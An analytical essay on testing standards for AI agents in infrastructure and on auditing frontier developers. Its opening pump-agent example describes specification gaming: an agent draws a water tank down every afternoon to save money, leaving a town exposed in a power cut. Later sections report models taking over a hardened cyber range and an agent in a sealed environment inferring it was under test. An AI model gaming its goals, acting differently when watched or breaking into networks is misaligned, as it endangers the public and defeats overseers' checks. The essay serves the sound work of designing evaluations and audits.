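**The limits catch a sensor failure.** One night the electronic level sensor sticks at 3.1 m. The reading doesn't rise, so the agent keeps two pumps running. They deliver 500 cubic metres an hour while the town uses 100, so the water rises half a metre an hour. The controller doesn't stop the pumps at 4.5 m because it reads the same broken sensor. After a little over three hours the water lifts the float, and the switch cuts the power about 35 minutes before the tank would have overflowed.

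The old automatic control also uses the stuck sensor, so falling back to it would not have helped. This is why the float switch must have its own way of detecting the water, and why the pumps stay off until someone has checked the tank.

An agent can fail without breaching its limits. The utility has told the agent to minimise the electricity bill. Each day the agent fills the tank to 4.4 m by noon and leaves the pumps off until 6 p.m., when the level has fallen to 2.15 m. This moves 1,800 cubic metres of pumping to cheaper hours. At 0.4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, it saves about $86 a day, or $31,500 a year if every day is the same. No alarm sounds, and the operator approves the schedule each morning because it breaks no rule.

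During a heatwave, the power fails at 6 p.m. At the afternoon rate of use, the tank will be empty in less than six hours, but the emergency generator takes seven hours to arrive. The old control would have left at least 3 metres of water in the tank, enough for eight hours. Power cuts like this are more likely when the grid is under most strain, which is often when electricity is most expensive. When the pipes lose pressure, dirty water can leak into them, and the town may have to boil its water for days.

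The May guidance calls this behaviour specification gaming, where an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Its example is an agent that disables security updates to maximise a computer's uptime. The pump agent gamed its specification without breaking a limit. The engineers chose 2 metres as a level the tank would rarely approach, but the agent took it there every afternoon.

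The utility could raise the minimum to 3.5 metres, but that would reduce the saving to about $12,600 a year. Raising it only when the grid operator warns of a shortage would cost less. Either way, someone has to notice the pattern first, and a weekly chart comparing the tank's lowest level with the same weeks of the previous year would probably make it obvious.

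## How can a standard be tested before infrastructure operators rely on it?

The utility with the pump agent had to find out for itself that a float switch needs its own way of detecting water, and that a tank can run dangerously low without setting off an alarm. Other utilities could learn this from the start if there were a standard for pump-scheduling agents. But a bad standard could do more harm than one bad agent, because hundreds of utilities might trust agents that they would otherwise watch closely.

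A test of a standard has to show whether assessors who follow it reach the right verdict on many systems, including bad ones. This takes more than testing the pump agent, which shows only whether one agent, set up in one way, keeps one tank within its limits. If a committee tries its draft standard on ten good agents and all ten pass, it learns very little, since a standard that passed everything would give the same result.

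Operators can reasonably rely on a standard if:

- different assessors reach the same verdict on the same system
- unsafe systems fail
- operators who follow it have fewer harmful events than they otherwise would
- operators, including small ones, can afford to follow it

Standards writers usually check a draft by asking for comments. NIST did this in 2025 with the outline of a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text for standards bodies to develop further. Comments can reveal unclear wording and missing topics, but they provide little evidence on any of the four points. A series of trials could provide more, beginning with the cheapest and least dangerous:

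| Trial | What happens | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Paper exercise | Assessors apply the draft to systems from past incidents | A system that caused a serious incident would have passed |
| Parallel assessment | Two teams separately assess the same systems | The teams disagree on more than one system in ten |
| Testbed or digital twin | Engineers plant faults and assessors look for them | Assessors miss a fault that could endanger people, or more than one in ten of the others |
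| Shadow operation | The AI advises a working plant but can't act | The required safeguards would have let a dangerous action through |
| Limited pilot | The AI acts at a few sites, where staff can return to the old control | The way back fails when staff need it, or small operators can't afford to comply |

These stopping rules are only examples. A committee should agree on its rules before the first trial, while nobody knows whose product they will exclude.

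### Paper exercises on past incidents

Suppose the draft standard for pump agents requires that equipment outside the agent's control enforce every limit, that at least one protection not share a sensor with the pump controller, and that an operator approve each day's schedule.

The committee first applies the draft to the night when the level sensor stuck. The draft handles this case well, because its second requirement would have forced the utility to fit an independent switch. The committee then applies it to the heatwave, when the agent had run the tank down to 2.15 metres by the time the power failed. That system would have passed, because every schedule stayed within the limits and an operator approved it. The committee therefore has to add a rule, perhaps that the tank must always hold enough water to last until backup power arrives. At this utility, that means seven hours at 300 cubic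 metres an hour, which is 2,100 cubic metres, or about 2.6 metres of depth.

Hindsight makes this exercise too easy. Assessors who know that a tank ran dry will look for reasons to fail the system, so the organisers should hide the outcomes and include systems that never had an incident. They should also withhold some incidents from the people drafting the standard, who could otherwise add a clause for each one and get a perfect score.

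AI agents have not been running infrastructure for long, so the committee would have to borrow cases from older automation. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, acted on a single sensor's reading, the same weakness as the pump controller's.

### Do two teams reach the same verdict?

In the next trial, two teams assess the same 40 systems without talking to each other. Suppose each team passes 20, and they agree on 32. Agreement of 80% sounds good, but two teams that tossed coins would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

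κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With *p*ₒ at 0.8 and *p*ₑ at 0.5, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Researchers often accept a kappa of 0.6, but it is low for a safety certificate. The teams disagree on eight systems, with each team passing four that the other fails. If a supplier that fails with one team can go to the other, 24 systems get a certificate instead of 20. With only 40 systems tested, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.85.

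The correction for chance matters most when nearly every system passes. If the two teams each fail four of the 40 systems but choose different ones, they agree that 32 systems pass but don't agree on any failure, and kappa falls to −0.11.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives organisations a four-stage method for designing an assessment around their own objectives. This flexibility is useful to a company that wants to understand its own system, but it also means that two assessors could follow the method correctly and design different tests.

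The same test can give different results depending on the computing power and software a model is given. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that their performance kept rising with more computing power, without reaching a plateau. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reports that the consultancy ranked the models by how well they broke into a live network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap. A standard therefore has to fix the computing budget and the tools for each test, or a supplier's result will depend on how much its assessor spent.

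National testing institutes have run several joint exercises. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes the third, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The institutes shared the work to develop a common method. For a parallel assessment, they would have to work separately and then compare verdicts.

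### NIST's ARIA pilot

The best public evidence on how much assessors' judgements can vary comes from NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) research programme. In its pilot, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The applications had to describe a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a user's diet, or plan a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for serious ones. For example, an application that gives away a plot twist might also give away private or dangerous information.

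NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, with red teamers who tried to make them break their rules, and with ordinary users in field tests. Seven annotators then judged 508 of the resulting dialogues. Asked whether an application had broken a rule, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (NIST, 2025). In a smaller set of calibrated judgements, they answered "yes" 49 times and "no" 218 times. Violations therefore made up 29% of the definite answers before calibration and 18% after it. The smaller set may have contained different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole drop. A certifier would have to know how much it explains before relying on either figure.

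The scores also depended on how NIST combined the results. The meal planner scored 6.30 out of 10 for risk with scripted prompts, 3.39 with red teamers and 2.80 with ordinary users. NIST's index takes the highest of the three, 6.30, while an average would have given 4.16. If a standard set a maximum risk score of 5, the meal planner would fail under NIST's method but pass under an average.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers several explanations for why results differed between scripted prompts and ordinary use. Users may have missed problems that trained annotators noticed, the application may have handled one-off scripted questions poorly, or the script may not have resembled real meal planning. Each explanation would call for a different change to a standard, but the pilot was too small to distinguish between them. The analysis drew on 19 field testers and 51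 red teamers. The paper does not rank the models because the scores don't yet account for uncertainty.

ARIA is a NIST research programme "not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes", according to an interview published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST wants to extend the approach to critical infrastructure. Before assessors use it on a pump agent, NIST would need to finish its planned work on measuring uncertainty and on deciding in advance how each question contributes to the score.

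### Testbeds and planted faults

Two teams of assessors can agree and both be wrong, so testing whether they catch unsafe systems requires giving them systems with known faults. An engineer might let the agent edit its own limits, connect the float switch to the same sensor as the controller, or set the fallback to start after ten hours instead of one. The assessors shouldn't know how many faults there are, and nobody who wrote the standard should plant them.

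Suppose the engineers prepare 20 systems with one fault each, and assessors who follow the standard reject 16. The detection rate is 80%, but with so few faults the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so the assessors might be missing nearly half of all such faults. To show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90%, they would have to find 29 faults out of 29, by the same calculation as for an agent's clean test runs.

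The engineers also need to include systems without faults, because assessors could catch every fault by failing everything. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pump agents on the market are unsafe, and the assessors pass 90% of the safe ones. At an 80% detection rate, they would certify 810 safe agents and 20 unsafe ones, so about 2.4% of certified agents would be unsafe. At a 56% detection rate, they would certify 44 unsafe agents, or about 5% of the total certified. Both rates are lower than the market's 10%, but a utility that took a certificate to mean "safe" would be wrong about twice as often with the lower detection rate.

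Operators can't let engineers plant faults in a working water system, so these trials need a testbed, a laboratory copy of the equipment. NIST has used a testbed to try out guidance as well as products. In 2019 it published example implementations of its cybersecurity profile for manufacturers, which it had tried on a simulated chemical process and a small robotic production line. NIST measured how the added security tools affected the network, the devices and production. These measurements help a manufacturer judge whether following the profile would slow its plant, but they don't show how many attacks the profile would prevent.

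The US national laboratories can test larger equipment. At Idaho National Laboratory in 2007, researchers wrecked a large diesel generator with computer commands alone, to show that a cyberattack could do physical damage. Few utilities would volunteer a generator for such a test, and a simulation might have left out the mechanical stress that destroyed the Idaho generator.

A digital twin is cheaper than a testbed but includes only what its builders put in. A twin of the town's water tank could calculate the level correctly from the pumps and the town's water use, but if its builders assumed that the level sensor always works, its simulations would never reveal the stuck sensor. Before using a twin, engineers should run it on old data from the plant, including data from breakdowns, and check that it reproduces what happened.

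The agent may also work out that it is in a digital twin. When the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research, despite the staff's precautions. An agent in a simulated waterworks might notice that no customer ever complains, and behave differently than it would at a real one.

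### What a cyber range shows and leaves out

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can safely study attacks. UK AISI has one that simulates an industrial control system, but its most informative result for standards writers comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weakness planted for models to find. It follows many recommended defensive practices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

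AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78%.

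The models found routes that the designers had not put there. Trials with planted faults can miss such problems because they measure how well assessors find faults that somebody has already thought of. Assessors could catch 29 out of 29 planted faults and still pass a system with a fault that nobody imagined. A committee can partly make up for this by also having a strong AI model search the testbed for weaknesses, then checking whether the standard covers them.

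It would be wrong to conclude that recommended defences are useless, because several conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems watching for an intrusion and responding to it.
- Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation.
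- A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The network was also unlike most companies' networks because it was small and had no real users or cloud services. However, the models could have done better with a bigger budget or a human guide. It is unclear from these runs how much of the success was due to the router mistake, but AISI could find out by correcting it and running the test again.

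Tests that include defenders are harder to run. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but that such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. If a network withstands an attack in one trial and falls in another, the second team of defenders may have been tired or inexperienced. The organisers would have to repeat the trial with several teams to separate the effect of the standard from the effect of the defenders.

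### Shadow operation and the cost of proving a benefit

In shadow operation, the AI receives live data from a working plant and proposes actions, but the existing system stays in control. Engineers record what the AI would have done and whether the standard's safeguards would have stopped it. This tests the safeguards with real weather, sensor faults and customers, without letting a bad proposal harm anyone.

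The weakness of shadow testing is that the agent's decisions are never carried out. The old pump control keeps the tank between 3 and 4.2 metres, so the agent starts each morning from a comfortable level. It might propose leaving the pumps off all afternoon, which would lower the tank to 2.15 metres, but the old control would keep the level up and nobody would see the shortage. Engineers can reduce this problem by feeding the agent's proposals into a digital twin, a simulation of the water system in which the level can fall.

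Shadow operation can also help to answer whether the standard reduces harm, which takes far more data than the earlier trials. Suppose agents set up in the usual way attempt 2 unsafe actions in every 1,000 tasks, and the committee hopes that the standard halves this. The number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

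where *p*₁ is 0.002 and *p*₂ is 0.001. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The answer is about 23,500 tasks in each group. That sounds like a lot, but it would produce only about 47 unsafe actions in one group and 23 or 24 in the other, and a smaller trial could easily miss the difference.

If a task is one daily pump schedule, a single utility would need 64 years to supply enough tasks for one group. A hundred utilities could do it in about eight months. But schedules at the same utility resemble each other, and even a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise the number of utilities needed to about 334 per group. Shadow operation can avoid part of this problem. Because neither agent controls the pumps, each utility can run one agent that follows the standard and one that doesn't on the same day's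 data, which removes many of the differences between utilities.

The committee could also count milder, more common errors, such as a schedule that leaves less water than the operator would like. If these fell from 20 per 1,000 tasks to 10, about 2,300 tasks per group would be enough to detect the difference. But a standard could reduce mild errors without affecting dangerous ones, so the committee would first need evidence that the two tend to rise and fall together.

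### Pilots and regulatory sandboxes

A limited pilot is the first trial in which the AI acts. The pump agent might run at five utilities that have full tanks, spare pumps and staff who have recently practised manual control. Each utility should have to show that it can return to its previous control method within a set time, once before the pilot starts and again on a random day during it.

The pilot also shows what the standard costs. The agent in the example saves about $12,600 a year if the tank never falls below 3.5 metres. If the utility needs a $15,000 assessment every year, following the standard costs more than the agent saves. The utility would then do without the agent, or use one without following the standard. Utilities that volunteer for a pilot usually have more money and better staff than others, so the committee should recruit some small ones and pay their costs.

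The EU's AI Act provides a legal setting for such pilots. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under the supervision of a national authority, which can suspend the work if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith does not face fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. The authority writes an exit report that the company can later use to help show that it complies with the Act. The Act originally gave each member state until August 2026 to have a sandbox running.

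Separate rules cover tests in real conditions outside a sandbox. Such tests can normally last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. People must be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. A pump schedule meets that condition if the operator can overrule it before water overflows, because an overflow can't be reversed.

Spain set up a pilot sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, partly to develop guides to the Act's requirements from work with real systems. Because a sandbox helps each participant comply, it mostly produces systems that pass. To find out whether unsafe systems fail, a standards committee would have to add faulty systems or follow the participants for years.

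Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot came closer to a trial of testing methods. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched it in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. The applications had to be in use or about to be, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. The foundation wanted the results to inform future standards and perhaps an accreditation scheme for testers.

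The organisers found that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. A standard that needs scarce experts will be slow and expensive to apply. The pilot also led to a draft starter kit of voluntary guidelines on four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial attacks. AI Verify Foundation has since presented 13 more pairs of organisations and testers. Each organisation is paired with a single tester, so the results do not show whether a second tester would have reached the same conclusions. Giving even five of the applications to two testers each would have given a first indication.

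Singapore has also run a trial of agents, described in CSA's *AI Agents*. Three government bodies and Google spent about four months testing agents that operate a computer as a person would, in three uses with different levels of risk. One was checking the quality of government software. Starting with a job like this is sensible because staff can review the agent's findings before anyone acts on them. A pump pilot could likewise begin with reading maintenance notes and then move on to schedules.

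### Models that change faster than trials finish

A model may be obsolete before the trials end. NIST had a draft plan for its ARIA pilot by May 2024 (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*) and published the report in November 2025. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, which was defeated by the first models AISI seriously tested on it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, while the shadow trial described above would take at least eight months.

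Supporters of trials can reply that much of a standard doesn't depend on the model. A float switch, for example, works the same way whichever model schedules the pumps. The committee can test once the rules on independent switches, stored water and practice at manual operation, and keep the results for years. It can also check whether two teams interpret the wording the same way. Only the parts that concern the model's behaviour, such as how often it acts on planted text, need new evidence for each release.

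This reply works for a switch that the agent can't reach, but less well for software protections. Zero Energy's defences would have looked strong enough if AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, but the next models got through the same network every time. Even if a standard keeps the same rule putting the agent in its own network zone, evidence that the zone holds applies only to models about as capable as the ones tested.

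Repeating a test costs much less than building it. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Once a standards body has a testbed and a collection of faults, it could test each major new model within days and suspend the certificates that no longer hold. It would have to keep adding faults, since suppliers will learn the old ones.

Evidence about harm can't arrive that quickly. A committee that waited for it would leave utilities without a standard while they were already buying agents. It therefore makes sense to publish once the assessors agree and the planted faults have been found. Until the larger trials finish, the committee should label the standard provisional and limit it to sites like the five in the pilot, where staff can run the pumps without the agent.

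## Who checks that developers follow the standards?

A utility can't inspect the company that trained its pump agent's model, so someone else has to check that the developer monitors its models, protects their weights and reports incidents as promised. In the United States, the checker is mostly the developer itself, an auditor it hires, or a state official who reads what it publishes.

### The White House Accord

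President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. According to the near-complete text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control:

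1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports

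Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

The accord doesn't say who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is plain from the accord's text. The accord also sets no maximum level of risk, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

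The administration's AI task force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the signatories (SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears in xAI's place) and agreed the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

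| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

Each company writes its own standards. Oddly, the auditors who are supposed to check them start a month before the standards have to exist. The board committees are to review compliance by the end of January, but the auditors have no deadline, and few will have had time to finish anything by then.

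### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, is binding. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and then relied on a group of experts whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53 left out several of SB 1047's disputed provisions, such as a compulsory "kill switch", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

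SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses, how it secures its model weights and how it involves outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises the risk assessment and the outside evaluators' role in it. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious incidents.

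SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't name a standard or require anyone to meet one. But if a developer's framework says it tests for misuse as NIST recommends, and it then doesn't, it has broken the law, even though NIST's advice is voluntary.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition may worry a company more than the fine does, because investors and customers can use a finding of false statements against it.

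SB 53 mostly penalizes developers for breaking their own commitments, so a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by committing to less. It may revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It doesn't have to hire an auditor, though California lawmakers are now interested in requiring audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

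*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is the fullest review of SB 53's first year. It argues that the law should be judged partly by the evidence it produces. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait, so California first requires companies to disclose what they know. Incidents that year provided documented cases of several risks that had been hypothetical.

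Verification is still the weaker half of the "trust but verify" approach. According to the report, California still has to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues want the state to build its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

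### New York and federal pre-emption

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI. A court could have ruled on whether a model was too dangerous to release. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. California has no such office. Singer and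 colleagues report that Illinois has a similar framework.

Congress could override all three through federal pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. The draft Great American AI Act would override many state laws.

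Developers have a fair complaint about fifty different sets of rules, but the laws passed so far are similar enough that one framework could largely satisfy them. Pre-emption would do most harm if Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, because the accord would then be the main check on American developers at home. A federal copy of SB 53 would avoid that. ARI objects that the copy would go out of date, since SB 53 gives no agency the power to update its requirements. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general write rules, but under the final text a state department only recommends changes to the legislature. A federal law could fix this by letting an agency turn good industry practice into minimum standards, as ARI proposes.

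### The parts of an audit

The word "audit" covers very different exercises. These two are invented, and both would satisfy the accord:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | The filter on its public chatbot | Every place where its agents can reach the internet, including internal tests |
| **Access** | Policies and three interviews with managers | Logs, staff, and permission to plant violations |
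| **Criterion** | The company follows its own procedures | The monitors miss fewer than 1% of violations |
| **Independence** | The auditor helped to design the filter | The auditor has no other business with the company, and its fee doesn't depend on the result |
| **Publication** | A press release that says the audit went well | The report, with a list of what the company removed and why |

Company A's audit would have missed all the escapes of 2026, because they happened during tests and didn't involve the public chatbot. A customer who saw only the two press releases couldn't tell the audits apart. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

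An internal audit team answers to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what the team could audit into models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and governance (such as who can stop a release). Findings about models are the most direct but go out of date fastest. The paper cites figures showing a major release about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three models entirely. Findings about who can stop a release last longer and cost less to obtain.

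Internal auditors can see secrets that a company would never show to outsiders, but the company pays their salaries. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, where a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists. The accord's second layer is weaker than this arrangement because the same team makes sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed, so it could be checking its own fixes.

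### Access and evidence

By September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes giving evaluators access from obtaining evidence.

For example, suppose a developer gives an auditor all 2 million records of what its agents did last month, and 200 of them, or one in 10,000, show an agent breaking into something. If the auditor reads 500 records at random, the chance of seeing at least one break-in is about 5%. The auditor could truthfully report that it had full access and found no violations, but the report would be nearly worthless. The auditor would have to read about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding a break-in.

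The result is worse if the company picks the 500. An auditor can do better by searching for suspicious network traffic instead of reading at random, or by planting violations to see whether the company's monitors catch them. Besides a login, both methods require the auditor to choose the sample, understand the systems well enough to know where to look, and have a criterion for failure. Auditors should report how many records they examined and who chose them, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the search was thorough.

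### Whether the evaluators are independent

On 18 September more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The forum wants evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, publish their methods and terms of access, and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also says that no frontier company should own evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that each company should let in several evaluators with different views.

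*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the forum's own members are closely tied to the industry through donors with interests in AI and staff who move between companies, charities and evaluators. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines the forum's detailed rules and finds that their check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

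Bak-Coleman's tone is hostile, and a tie to the industry doesn't prove that anyone softened a report. People who have never worked near a frontier company may also not know where to look. The same movement of staff affects people who write about oversight. One Carnegie report author now works at Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the report's advisory group is at OpenAI. Waiting periods between jobs would help, but would sacrifice some expertise.

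He also objects that a company can decline to invite evaluators back, which gives them a reason to be gentle even if they take no money. This objection is harder to answer, and financial auditing has long had the same problem. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning most such side work and creating a body to inspect the auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions resemble the ban, but no equivalent body inspects AI evaluators.

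### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 reports on Anthropic are the best public example of an outside check on a frontier developer. They examined only how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and they used Anthropic's own criterion, a doubling of the pace of progress. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

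Anthropic let METR publish a finding that contradicted one of Anthropic's own official reports. A company that wanted only a favorable review would have chosen a different evaluator or a safer question. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That reason may well be sound, since the methods that doubled one company's pace would interest every competitor. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's estimate on trust.

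Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The November reports suggest that the approach can correct the company on a question it has agreed to open to review, but they provide little evidence about questions it hasn't opened. A second evaluator or a government office could read the unredacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion, without revealing any methods. SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents they publish, and the same rule would suit auditors' reports.

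### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on what employees feel free to say. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement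 about safety.

Without the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, even by someone whose job includes talking to evaluators. Either way, OpenAI employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell METR, and an evaluator who hears only approved answers will learn less. Existing law gives these employees limited help. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator.

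A contract could remove much of the doubt by naming the subjects that staff may discuss with the evaluator without asking a manager, and by requiring the company to tell the evaluator if it disciplines anyone over those conversations.

### Four ways to check

Private audits are only one of the options:

| | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-declaration** | None | Highest | Immediate | Lowest |
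| **Private audit** | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | High, but few people have it | Weeks or months | Moderate to high; the developer usually pays |
| **Government inspection** | From the company, high; from politics, less so | Varies; strong on classified threats | Slow to set up, then about a month per model | High; taxpayers or fees pay |
| **Insurance** | High up to the policy limit | Low at first; improves with claims | Fast at renewal, slow to learn | The premium, partly offset by safer practice |

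The best argument for **self-declaration** is that the developer knows its models better than anyone and can report what it learns the same day. European manufacturers of many ordinary products declare that their own products comply with the law, and this works fairly well because buyers discover most defects and regulators can punish false declarations. Self-declaration suits AI systems whose failures are visible and easy to reverse, but it suits frontier models less well because a buyer won't notice that a developer has skipped a test for sabotage.

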